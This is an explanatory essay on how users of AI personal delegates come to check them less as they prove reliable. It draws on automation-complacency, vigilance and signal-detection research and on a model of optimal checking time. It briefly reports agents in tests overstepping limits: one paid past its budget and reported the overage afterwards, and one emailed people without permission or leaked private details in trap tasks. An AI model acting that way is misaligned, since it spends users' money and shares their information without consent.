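# Why people stop checking an AI delegate that is usually right about them

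## What a personal delegate does and how its user can review it

A personal delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, for example by buying things, arranging meetings or answering messages. When its instructions don't cover a case, it relies on a model of what that person wants, drawn from past orders, stated preferences, a calendar and old correspondence. Unlike a chatbot, which only gives its user text to act on, a delegate spends the money or sends the reply itself. When it is usually right, its user tends to check its work less often, and the few mistakes it still makes may go unnoticed. People who study automation disagree about how much that matters.

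Ines, an invented user, connects a delegate to her email, calendar and payment card in January. It reorders groceries every week, finds times for meetings, and answers routine mail such as delivery queries, sign-up sheets from her son's school, and a neighbour's question about a spare key. At first she approves every action. In April she turns on auto-approve for grocery orders under $80. This setting lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each action. By autumn she has extended it to meetings and most replies, and she reads a weekly summary when she has time. By December the delegate has taken about 1,000 actions, counting each order, booking and reply as one.

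### Three kinds of error

An error is any action that Ines would reject if she were fully informed about it. This standard is demanding because it includes mistakes she never hears about.

In an execution error, the delegate has the right intention but carries it out wrongly. For example, it means to book the dentist for the 14th and enters the 4th. That error is easy to see, but others are much harder to spot. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop in which AI models chose one product from a page of eight. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. The three models in the main experiment also favoured products in the top row, whatever the products were. These are 2025 models, and the newer ones in the study made fewer such mistakes than the older ones. A buyer would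 still struggle to notice such a mistake, because the order confirmation shows the right product at a believable price.

A preference error occurs when a delegate correctly carries out an action the user didn't want. For example, Ines's delegate orders the dark-roast coffee she bought four times last winter, in the right size and from the usual shop. But she bought it for her father, who was staying with her, and she can't stand it herself. The order looks correct to anyone who doesn't know why she bought the coffee before.

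An omission is something the delegate should have done, shown or said but didn't, so nothing in its output points to the mistake. For example, the school writes that a form for a class trip is due on Friday, and the delegate files the message with the newsletters. Agents make this kind of mistake in tests. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of shops, inboxes and phone lines, with a simulated user who could answer questions. When that user postponed a decision until after the weekend, a base model (a language model with tools and a one-sentence instruction to act for its user) only replied, or offered a reminder but never set one. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday digital errands, describes the same problem in finished work, where a comparison that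 leaves out a product the user asked about, or an itinerary without essential logistics, can look complete.

Omissions are awkward to count because they are not actions in the ordinary sense. Anyone who includes the unanswered school message in the total has to count leaving it alone as an action.

### Forms of review

Review is any look the user takes at the delegate's work, whether before, during or after the act.

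Approval before the act stops an error before it does any harm, provided that the request shows what is wrong. Ines can catch a wrong date when she reads "Dentist, 4th, 10:00", but she can't catch the cheaper toothpaste because the request doesn't mention it. Approval also depends on the delegate asking. When shipping costs pushed an order over budget in Olieslagers and colleagues' simulated world, the base model paid and reported the overage afterwards, while Fo, an assistant sold by the researchers' company, Wajo, stopped at checkout.

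Fo's caution makes more work for its user, who has to answer more questions, a good share of them unnecessary. On tasks where the right move was to hold back or check first, the simulated user had to answer Fo 0.82 times per run, against 0.23 to 0.50 times for the base models. On matched tasks where the answer was always yes, so that Fo did not need to ask, the user still had to answer it 0.42 times per run, against 0.06 to 0.19 times for the base models.

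Watching means following the delegate while it works. The user can catch wrong clicks and badly filled forms that a tidy summary would leave out, and can step in. But the user can't see anything that never reaches the screen, and watching uses up the time that Ines hoped to save. Judging a run from the outside is also difficult. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on purchases, bookings and forms on live websites. It recorded video, screenshots, network traffic, messages and browser actions, and gave an AI judge the record of a person doing the same task for comparison. On two models' runs that people also graded, the judge agreed with the human graders 93% and 85% of the time. Ines has only the browser window, with no record of a person doing the task to compare.

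After the delegate has acted, its user can check receipts, sent mail, the calendar and delivered parcels. Preference errors tend to come out at this stage, when the user has tasted the coffee that the delegate bought. But by then a sent email or a paid deposit is hard to take back. The evidence can also change before the user checks it. Huang and colleagues scored a fixed set of agent outputs against the web pages that the agents had cited, then scored the same outputs again 30 days later. The mean score fell from 69% to 61% because the pages had changed. A user who reviews a purchase a month late likewise has to separate the delegate's mistakes from later changes in price and availability.

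In a spot check, the user examines a sample of the delegate's actions closely and lets the rest go through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are errors and Ines checks 100 at random. On average, her sample will include two of the errors and miss the other 18, and there is roughly one chance in eight that it will include none. Spot checks are a decent way to estimate how good a delegate is, but they miss most of its errors. When errors are rare, even the estimate is unreliable.

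Ines can use every one of these checks and still not find the missed school form. No approval request appears, the screen shows nothing odd, and the sent folder contains no bad reply. To find the form, she has to open the inbox and read the mail herself, which is the job she delegated.

### Counting what gets through

Say that the delegate made 20 errors in its 1,000 actions and that Ines found 5 of them. The error rate is the share of actions she would reject if fully informed, here 2%, and reliability is the remainder, 98%. The catch rate is the share of errors that she finds, 5 out of 20 or 25%, which makes the miss rate 75%. Escaped errors are the errors that happen and that nobody catches, as a share of all actions:

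escaped errors = error rate × miss rate = 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015

That is 15 actions in 1,000. Ines cannot calculate this because she knows only about the 5 errors she found and has no way of knowing there were 20 in total. To her, the delegate looks 99.5% reliable.

The reliability paradox is the idea that a more reliable delegate can leave its user more exposed to the errors that remain. The weak form is that as reliability rises, the user becomes more likely to miss each error. The strong form is that the user misses more errors in total. People often shift from one form to the other.

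Suppose an earlier version of the delegate made 40 errors a year and Ines, who was wary of it, caught 30, so 10 escaped. The new version makes 20 errors and she catches 5, so 15 escape. The strong form is then true of her, because more errors escape even though the delegate makes half as many. If she had caught 12 of the 20, only 8 would have escaped. Her miss rate would still have risen from 25% to 40%, so the weak form would hold, but she would have been better off. Whether more errors escape depends on how fast her catch rate falls as the delegate's error rate falls.

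### How often delegates are right in 2026

The 98% above is made up. Published studies measure either how well a model predicts one person's choices or how often an agent finishes an errand.

Much of the research on prediction uses "digital twins", which are language models that receive information about one person, such as past survey answers, and predict what that person would say or do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results for 2,058 US respondents who had answered personality tests, economic games and a 40-question pricing study. The twins matched about 72% of individual answers, which is 88% of the rate at which respondents repeated their own answers when asked again. The respondents therefore agreed with themselves only about 82% of the time, so even a flawless model of Ines would sometimes buy what she wanted last month instead of what she wants now. However, these are survey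 answers, given with no money at stake.

A delegate can also have a high average accuracy without knowing much about what sets its user apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models can predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many configurations stayed close to what one would guess for the general population. GPT-4, now an old model, was the clearest exception, and only for some traits. A delegate that made such general guesses would be right about Ines where Ines is like most people. It would seem usually right, but its errors would fall on the unusual tastes that a personal delegate is supposed to know.

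Results from actual shopping seem worse. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and then a twin of each person repeated the tasks. The twins did well at predicting whether the person would buy anything (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The 2% figure overstates the problem, since a shop may stock dozens of products that a person would be happy with, and the same person shopping twice might not pick the same one either. Still, it means the 0.9 can't be taken as evidence that a twin can predict which product its person would buy.

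How often a delegate finishes an errand depends a lot on the test. ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live sites and blocks the last request so that no order goes through. The best of eight models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of all tasks and 23.1% of travel tasks. Newer models do better on other tests, which are not directly comparable. In EverydayBench, which covers choosing products and planning trips but not paying, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead with a strict pass on 54.55% of 77 tasks, and 32.30% of all runs across 23 configurations passed. In the simulated errands of Olieslagers and colleagues, base models completed 50% to 64%, with Opus 5.5 the highest, and Fo completed 71%. Fo's result deserves somewhat less trust because the company tested its own product in a world that it built, though the paper does report where Fo did worse.

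None of these results is "usually right" in the sense of 98%. But a 64% completion rate doesn't mean a 36% error rate, because many failures in these tests are easy to notice. Websites block the agent as a bot, or the agent gives up before the final step, and the user soon finds out that there is no booking. The failures that matter for review are the ones the user doesn't notice, and completion rates don't distinguish them from the rest.

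Olieslagers and colleagues come closest to counting harmful acts. They used trap tasks in which a careless assistant would email someone without permission or leak a private detail. After reading every flagged case, they found clear harm in 15 of 174 runs for Opus 5.5 and in none of 172 for Fo. Because the tasks were designed to provoke harmful acts, these rates are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in everyday use.

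The tests also lean towards hard errands, while most of what Ines delegates is easy and repetitive. A weekly grocery order from a list she has already corrected may well go right 98 times in 100, but that figure is a guess, because none of these studies followed a real user through months of routine delegation. The safest conclusion is that a delegate could plausibly be "usually right" on narrow, repeated tasks, but so far is not on open-ended ones.

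### How much people say they would hand over

Most people say they would not start by giving an agent as much freedom as Ines eventually did. In a survey of 25,590 people by the consultancy Accenture, 74% were ready to hand an agent their routine shopping chores, while roughly a tenth would let it buy on its own. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a study of when a shopping agent may buy without asking, gives these figures and cites a press report for them. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) is Accenture's own report on the survey, which was conducted online in 16 countries between 7 and 22 January 2026.

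The original wording is narrower than the second-hand version. The 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks, such as reordering, renewing a subscription or resolving a complaint, strictly on instruction. On a separate question, 32% would let the agent choose what to buy within set limits if they approved the choice before payment. Accenture's web summary, *Talk to my AI agent* (2026), describes this arrangement slightly differently, with the 32% making the payment themselves. Only 9% would let an agent start and complete purchases alone. The figures are similar for routine replenishment, which includes groceries, at 74.4%, 30.8% and 8.6%.

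These results call for some caution because the survey asked hypothetical questions and its publisher advises companies on selling to AI agents. The survey also reports that 74% of respondents trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, which is hard to reconcile with the 9%. The low figure does have support from a second source, Gartner (2026), which surveyed 322 US consumers in the same month and found that no more than 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies.

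So most people say they want to approve a delegate's actions beforehand, at least for purchases. But they say this before having used a delegate, and 31% of Accenture's respondents said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. Ines became more comfortable in this way between January and autumn.

What she did can be read in three ways. She may have slipped into automation complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well. Checking less may instead be sensible, because below some break-even error rate the effort of checking outweighs the harm from the errors it would catch. Or she may be supervising differently, as other experienced users do, by letting routine actions run and stepping in where she expects trouble.

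## The view that people watch reliable automation too little

Ines would surprise few researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Since the 1940s they have tested people who supervise radar screens, cockpits and control rooms, and have repeatedly found that people are bad at watching for a machine to go wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes her on the two kinds of job that remain, "to monitor" and "to take over". She thought both were hard for people to do well. Even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more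 than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and people have to do it when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

By autumn Ines has a mild case of this. She has not done a weekly shop herself for months, so she no longer remembers what things cost. She has also lost track of which school messages tend to matter. She would need to know these things to spot a bad order or a missing form.

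There are three reasons to expect her to miss errors. Her attention goes to other things, people detect less the longer they watch, and people tend to overlook rare errors. The evidence for these reasons varies a lot in quality and in how well it applies to a delegate.

### Attention goes to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For some people, the software's reliability (here, the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,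 people with the constant software were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the alternating kind.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what was apparently the first of the two experiments in that paper, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 at high reliability, leaving two for the person, and nine at low reliability, leaving seven. When it missed one, a pointer shifted off centre while a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

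The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. The alternating group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

These people knew that the software was imperfect, because the researchers had told them so and had told them to supervise it. The researchers had also told them to focus on steering and fuel, which partly explains where they directed their attention. But the alternating group had the same instructions, watched the gauges much better, and was no worse at steering or fuel management, so its extra watching doesn't seem to have harmed anything the researchers measured. This is strong evidence that people can watch too little, because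 it is hard to argue that the constant group was saving its effort for something more useful.

This work found a difference between automation whose reliability stayed constant and automation whose reliability changed. It doesn't prove that people watch automation less closely the more reliable it is, although writers often cite it for that. Within the constant group, people with 87.5% reliability and people with 56.25% did not differ significantly in how many failures they detected, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. With 24 people spread over four arrangements, that comparison had only about six people on each side and could easily have missed a real difference. On this evidence, Ines would stay alert with a delegate that alternated between good and bad weeks, but not with one that was steadily mediocre.

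Even the experiment's "high" reliability level, 87.5%, would be very poor for a delegate. Ines would have 125 errors in her 1,000 actions instead of 20. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that even with automation that is at least 99% reliable, complacency could still hurt performance after a total failure, but they did not test this.

Other experiments did vary the level of reliability. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Failure Rate on Monitoring Performance*, found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who watched the gauges without any automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested reliability levels that they describe as realistic. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several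 displays, and the researchers also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose, as people gained experience with the system, and when the displays took more mental effort to monitor.

That is much closer to Ines's situation, since she has months of experience with a delegate that seldom fails. The evidence is fairly thin, though. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, describes two studies so similar to these that they are probably the same ones, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence. The dissertation also reports that people who trusted the automation more, by their own account, monitored it less well. This doesn't establish that trust caused the poor monitoring, because high reliability could have produced both.

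People can also miss a failure because they looked and saw nothing wrong. Schuler (2024) measured checking more directly in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of experiments in which an automated system either raised an alarm or stayed silent, and people could consult further information before acting. People more often obeyed alarms without checking as the alarms became more accurate, and the same was true of accepting silences. The estimated slope of checking against accuracy was −0.90 for silences and −0.52 for alarms, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

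The result for silences matters most for a delegate. When Ines's delegate files the school's message with the newsletters and says nothing, she has to interpret its silence, and in her experience silence means all is well. However, the slopes don't show whether people check too little, because checking a very reliable alarm as often as a very unreliable one would waste time.

Clearer evidence of too little checking comes from earlier studies described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults. In the version of the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, participants could verify most diagnoses by clicking to open two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. In the earlier studies, between 21% and 75% of participants,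 depending on the study, followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and few people who had checked all the necessary readings made the same mistake.

People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to skip the checks. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more than a run of good results did. One spoiled birthday delivery might therefore undo months of complacency in Ines. But only errors she notices can have this effect, so the 15 she missed last year did not make her more careful.

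There is also evidence that people rely on good automation too little. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to judge whether a signal was present, with advice from an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgements, but people gave the advice too little weight, so they fell further short of the best possible score with a good aid than with a poor one. They had formed their own view of the case and held on to it too firmly. Ines usually has no view about a delivery query until she opens it, so the result is a poor guide to her behaviour. Still, it shows that people don't always trust reliable machines too much.

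### Detection falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed signals. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that isolated the boring part of the job and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A person sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, one each second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far, and the person had to press a key.

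Watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, and performance then levelled off. This tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer people watch for them is called the vigilance decrement. In further tests, Mackworth told watchers after each double jump whether they had caught it, and most of the decline disappeared.

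The vigilance decrement is different from complacency, because it occurred with Mackworth's clock, which had no automation to trust. A watcher can know that another signal is coming and still miss it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* treats the vigilance decrement and complacency as separate problems for pilots and suggests that complacency may also let the mind wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether minds wander more when automation is more reliable and found that they did not. The experiment had only 16 participants, all volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, so it could have missed a modest effect.

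Ines rarely keeps this kind of watch. She approves a booking in a few seconds and reads her weekly summary in a few minutes, and Mackworth's watchers were still doing reasonably well after several minutes. His result would apply if she watched an agent fill in a long insurance form, or worked through 200 saved-up approvals in one evening. It can't explain why she reviews less in October than in January. Bailey and Scerbo's participants also got worse with experience, but over separate sessions, and they may have learned over time that there was seldom anything to find.

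### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, imitated the job by having volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

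This result is a clean example of the weak form of the reliability paradox, because the tools were no harder to see when they were rare. It doesn't support the strong form, because the volunteers missed fewer tools per hundred pictures when tools were rare, 0.3 at the lowest prevalence compared with 3.5 at the highest.

One cause is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another is a change in how suspicious something must look before a person reports it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell an error from a correct action) from their threshold (how much suspicion it takes before they say "error"). The threshold can change while the sensitivity stays the same.

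Suppose that each request on Ines's approval screen gives her some degree of suspicion, on a numerical scale. Correct actions average 0 and wrong ones average 2. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2 is her sensitivity, and it doesn't change. She queries any action whose score is above her threshold. If missing an error costs her as much as querying a correct action, the threshold that gives her the fewest mistakes overall is

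threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is the share of actions that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. The rarer the errors, the higher this threshold goes.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Best threshold | Errors she misses | Correct actions she queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 3.65 | 95% | 0.01% |

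At an error rate of 2%, Ines would miss 83% of the errors, compared with 16% if half of the actions were wrong, even though she reads every request and isn't tired or careless. In 1,000 actions, she would miss about 17 of the 20 errors and query about two correct actions. If she kept her threshold at 1, she would miss only about three errors but query about 155 correct actions, and most people would give that up within a week.

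A missed error and a needless query need not be equally bad. If a missed error were 49 times as bad, the best threshold at a 2% error rate would be back at 1. A high threshold is therefore a mistake only when someone gives misses too little weight.

The last row of the table shows how the problem can reinforce itself. Ines can count only the errors she found, so she estimates the error rate at 0.5%. If she sets her threshold by that figure, she will miss 95% of the errors she looks at and find about one. The delegate will then seem even more reliable, and she will have reason to raise her threshold again. These figures come from a simple model, and nobody has shown that users of delegates behave this way. But the model adds only one assumption to the standard theory, which is that people judge how common errors are from the errors they find.

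Part of the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory may come from errors in pressing keys. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back an answer they had just given, and most of the effect went away. Their participants had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, then ran a series of experiments on the same problem and found the effect very robust. Low prevalence had shifted people's thresholds without changing their sensitivity, and several attempts to improve those thresholds failed.

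Both results could hold for delegates. An undo button is easy to provide and would help people who approve a request and then have second thoughts, but it would not help when the request never seemed suspicious enough to question.

### What planted errors can do

Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so a system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It then notifies the screener that the weapon was fictional, whether or not the screener spotted it. This makes targets more common, gives screeners the feedback that Mackworth's first watchers lacked, and lets supervisors measure how many weapons each screener catches.

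Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, found some evidence that extra targets help. They tested 125 new officers at the end of their training, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the officers got full feedback. The fifth was like the first three. The officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block, as expected, but they also did better in the fifth than in the first three. So a burst of common targets improved their search for rare ones, at least for a while. This is only indirect evidence for planting images of weapons throughout a normal shift, where the planted images are still few.

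A delegate could do something similar by occasionally proposing a deliberately wrong order and cancelling it if Ines approves. In the model above, about 89 planted errors a year would raise the share of wrong actions on her screen from 2% to 10%. If she couldn't tell planted errors from real ones, she would then miss about 11 of the 20 real errors instead of 17. To catch those six extra errors, she would query about 16 more correct actions and deal with the 89 planted errors. That doesn't seem worthwhile for groceries, but it could be for payments above some large amount.

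Planted errors also train people to find errors like the planted ones. A delegate can easily plant a wrong date or a doubled quantity, but a convincing preference error is harder to plant because the delegate has to know which plausible order Ines would reject. If it had known she would reject the dark-roast coffee, it would not have ordered it.

### Doing more of the job is different from being right more often

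Automation can be equally reliable whether it does a little of a job or all of it. Researchers call the amount it does the degree of automation, and they usually divide the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher when a delegate picks a dentist appointment than when it lists three possible ones, and higher still when it also books the appointment. When Ines turned on auto-approve in April, she raised the degree without changing the reliability. A better model under the same settings would raise only the reliability.

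A higher degree of automation also causes problems. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared more automation with less. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, they found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but people understood less of what was going on and did worse when they had to take the job back. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

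More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51 across 16 studies, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34 across nine studies). Only five of the nine studies found that decline. It seemed greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, but this is only a reasonable suspicion, because it comes from a comparison of six studies made after the fact.

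Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment with two aids for pilots. One identified which part of the aircraft was icing up, and the other also recommended what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended an action, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

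Manzey and colleagues also describe a study with the opposite result. People spent more time checking an aid's diagnoses when it would act by itself unless they vetoed it than when it only made recommendations. The two conditions also differed in time pressure, which makes the comparison less clear, but an AI delegate could copy the veto arrangement by announcing each reply ten minutes before sending it. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, complacency appeared at every degree of automation tested and did not vary with the degree.

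The pooled result applies only partly to delegates. The nine studies of failure mostly concern a breakdown that people know about, after which they must do the job by hand. For Ines, the equivalent is the week her delegate stops working and she has to remember how the school's sign-up system works. The result supports Bainbridge's worry about taking over, but it has much less bearing on the cheaper toothpaste that the delegate overlooked, because nothing breaks down and Ines never finds out that there was anything to take over. The experiments also varied how much the automation did, so they can't show what happens to a user's attention when a delegate doing the same job becomes more accurate.

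### From the console to the phone

The experiments on complacency may not apply to Ines at all, because she has only one job when she approves a request on her sofa. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Parasuraman and colleagues had found the same in 1993, when people whose only job was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability changed.

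Research in health care gives some reason to doubt that this makes her safe. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera compared research on cockpits and control rooms with research on clinical software, and found over-reliance in health-care studies where the decision was the participant's only task. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports their explanation that the difficulty of monitoring and interpreting an automated aid plays a significant part. A person can give a recommendation their full attention and still accept it because checking it properly is hard.

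In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to alerts about simulated fetal heart-rate traces. The alerts had low reliability, high reliability or a single error. No participant in the single-error condition rejected the wrong alert. They may have trusted it because the system had always been right before, or the trace may have been hard to read. An approval request from an AI delegate can combine both problems, because the delegate has a good record and the request leaves out information the user needs to judge it.

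Ines does have competing tasks, though they aren't on the same screen. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) lists workload, the consistency of the automation and the visibility of its state among the things that affect monitoring. In the flight simulation the gauges were a glance away from the steering task, but Ines has to stop what she is doing, open an app and find the right entry, and nothing prompts her to do so after she extends auto-approve. If people neglect a gauge in plain view, they probably won't do better with a log they have to look for. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it, so there is no reason to expect Ines to grow out of it.

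Of the three mechanisms, the movement of attention applies most clearly to Ines, and it explains the errors she misses because she never looks. Time on watch hardly applies, except in long sittings. Rarity applies when she does look, and its effect may be even stronger for her than for Wolfe's volunteers, who knew they were looking for tools and had to give an answer for every picture. Ines doesn't know in advance what an error will look like. "Dentist, 4th, 10:00" arrives after some fifty requests that were fine, in the same format, and it looks wrong only if she remembers that the appointment was meant for the 14th.

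None of this measures how much less Ines checks than she should. The experimenters could call their participants complacent because they had set a standard, which was to watch the gauges and catch every failure. Nobody has set such a standard for Ines. She took on a delegate so she could stop looking at grocery orders, and catching every error could take as long as doing the shopping herself. We can say she checks too little only if we know how much harm the missed errors do her and how much time and effort checking would take.

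## The view that checking less is the sensible response

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that catching every failure is the wrong standard for the complacency experiments. A person watching several displays can look at only one at a time, so even with a perfect schedule of glances they will miss signals that come and go while they are looking elsewhere. A researcher therefore can't infer complacency from a missed failure alone, and has to show that the person looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

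Suppose someone in the flight simulation glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds and otherwise concentrated on steering. They would miss about half the failures, because each one gave them ten seconds to respond. That could still be the right schedule if steering badly does more harm than missing a failure. Someone else could look far too seldom and still catch every failure by luck.

Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigation, quotes them as adding that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The article also describes a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who wanted investigators to ask whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. Ines would be mistaken if she believed that her delegate never gets a date wrong, but not if she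 knew that it sometimes does and didn't mind.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation in which software handled one of several tasks, assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and applied the model to existing data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring. The improvement counts against the idea that a good record gradually makes people complacent, though their monitoring was still well short of optimal at the start.

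In that model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. If this held for Ines, she would have no reason to check less as her delegate improved. But the result depends on which losses the model includes. If it includes both the time spent checking and the harm from each missed error, the best amount of checking does depend on the error rate.

### How long to check a flight booking

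Suppose the delegate wants to book a flight and asks Ines to approve it. The date or the airport may be wrong, and she has to spend time checking to find out. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a person should spend on a similar task, checking an AI's draft. The paper is an October preprint by an independent researcher, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

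If the booking contains an error and Ines checks for V minutes, then

chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−V / k)

where k is the average time it takes her to find an error that is there. The formula assumes that each further minute gives her the same chance of finding an error she hasn't found yet. If k is 3 minutes, she finds 63% of errors in three minutes, 86% in six and 95% in nine.

An error costs her R minutes to fix if she finds it and c minutes, a larger number, if she doesn't. Both can include money, converted at whatever an hour is worth to her. If q is the chance that the booking contains an error, her expected cost in minutes is

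cost = V + q × R + q × (c − R) × exp(−V / k)

The first term is the time she spends checking. The second is the repair work, which would be needed even if she found every error. The third is the extra harm from the errors she misses.

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term. It also reduces the third term, at a rate of q × (c − R) / k × exp(−V / k) minutes per minute. This saving is greatest at the start and falls as she goes on, because she has probably found the error by then if there was one. She should stop when another minute saves only a minute. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for V gives

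best V = k × ln(q / q∗), where q∗ = k / (c − R)

When the error rate q is below the break-even rate q∗, the burden of even the first moment of checking outweighs its benefit, so the best amount of checking, V, is zero.

For the flight, suppose k is 3 minutes, fixing an error before payment takes 10 minutes, and the money and trouble lost to a wrong ticket are equivalent to 600 minutes of Ines's time. The break-even rate is then 3 / (600 − 10), or about 0.51%.

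| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Expected cost with best checking | Expected cost with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 min | 95% | 0.51% | 12.9 min | 60 min |
| 5% | 6.9 min | 90% | 0.51% | 10.4 min | 30 min |
| 2% | 4.1 min | 75% | 0.51% | 7.3 min | 12 min |
| 1% | 2.0 min | 49% | 0.51% | 5.1 min | 6 min |
| 0.3% | none | 0% | 0.3% | 1.8 min | 1.8 min |

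At an error rate of 5%, Ines should check for about seven minutes, and she would lose nearly 20 minutes per booking on average by skipping the check. At 1%, she should check for two minutes, and she would lose less than one by skipping it. At 0.3%, she shouldn't check at all. As the error rate falls over the years, she would rightly spend less and less time checking bookings, even though she would miss a growing share of the errors.

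Lijo credits the mathematics to Bernard Koopman, who developed a theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s and published a general solution in 1957. Koopman asked how to divide a limited search among many places, whereas checking Ines's booking is a search of only one. He concluded that the searcher should look only in places where the target is likely enough to be, and leave each of those with the same remaining chance of having missed it.

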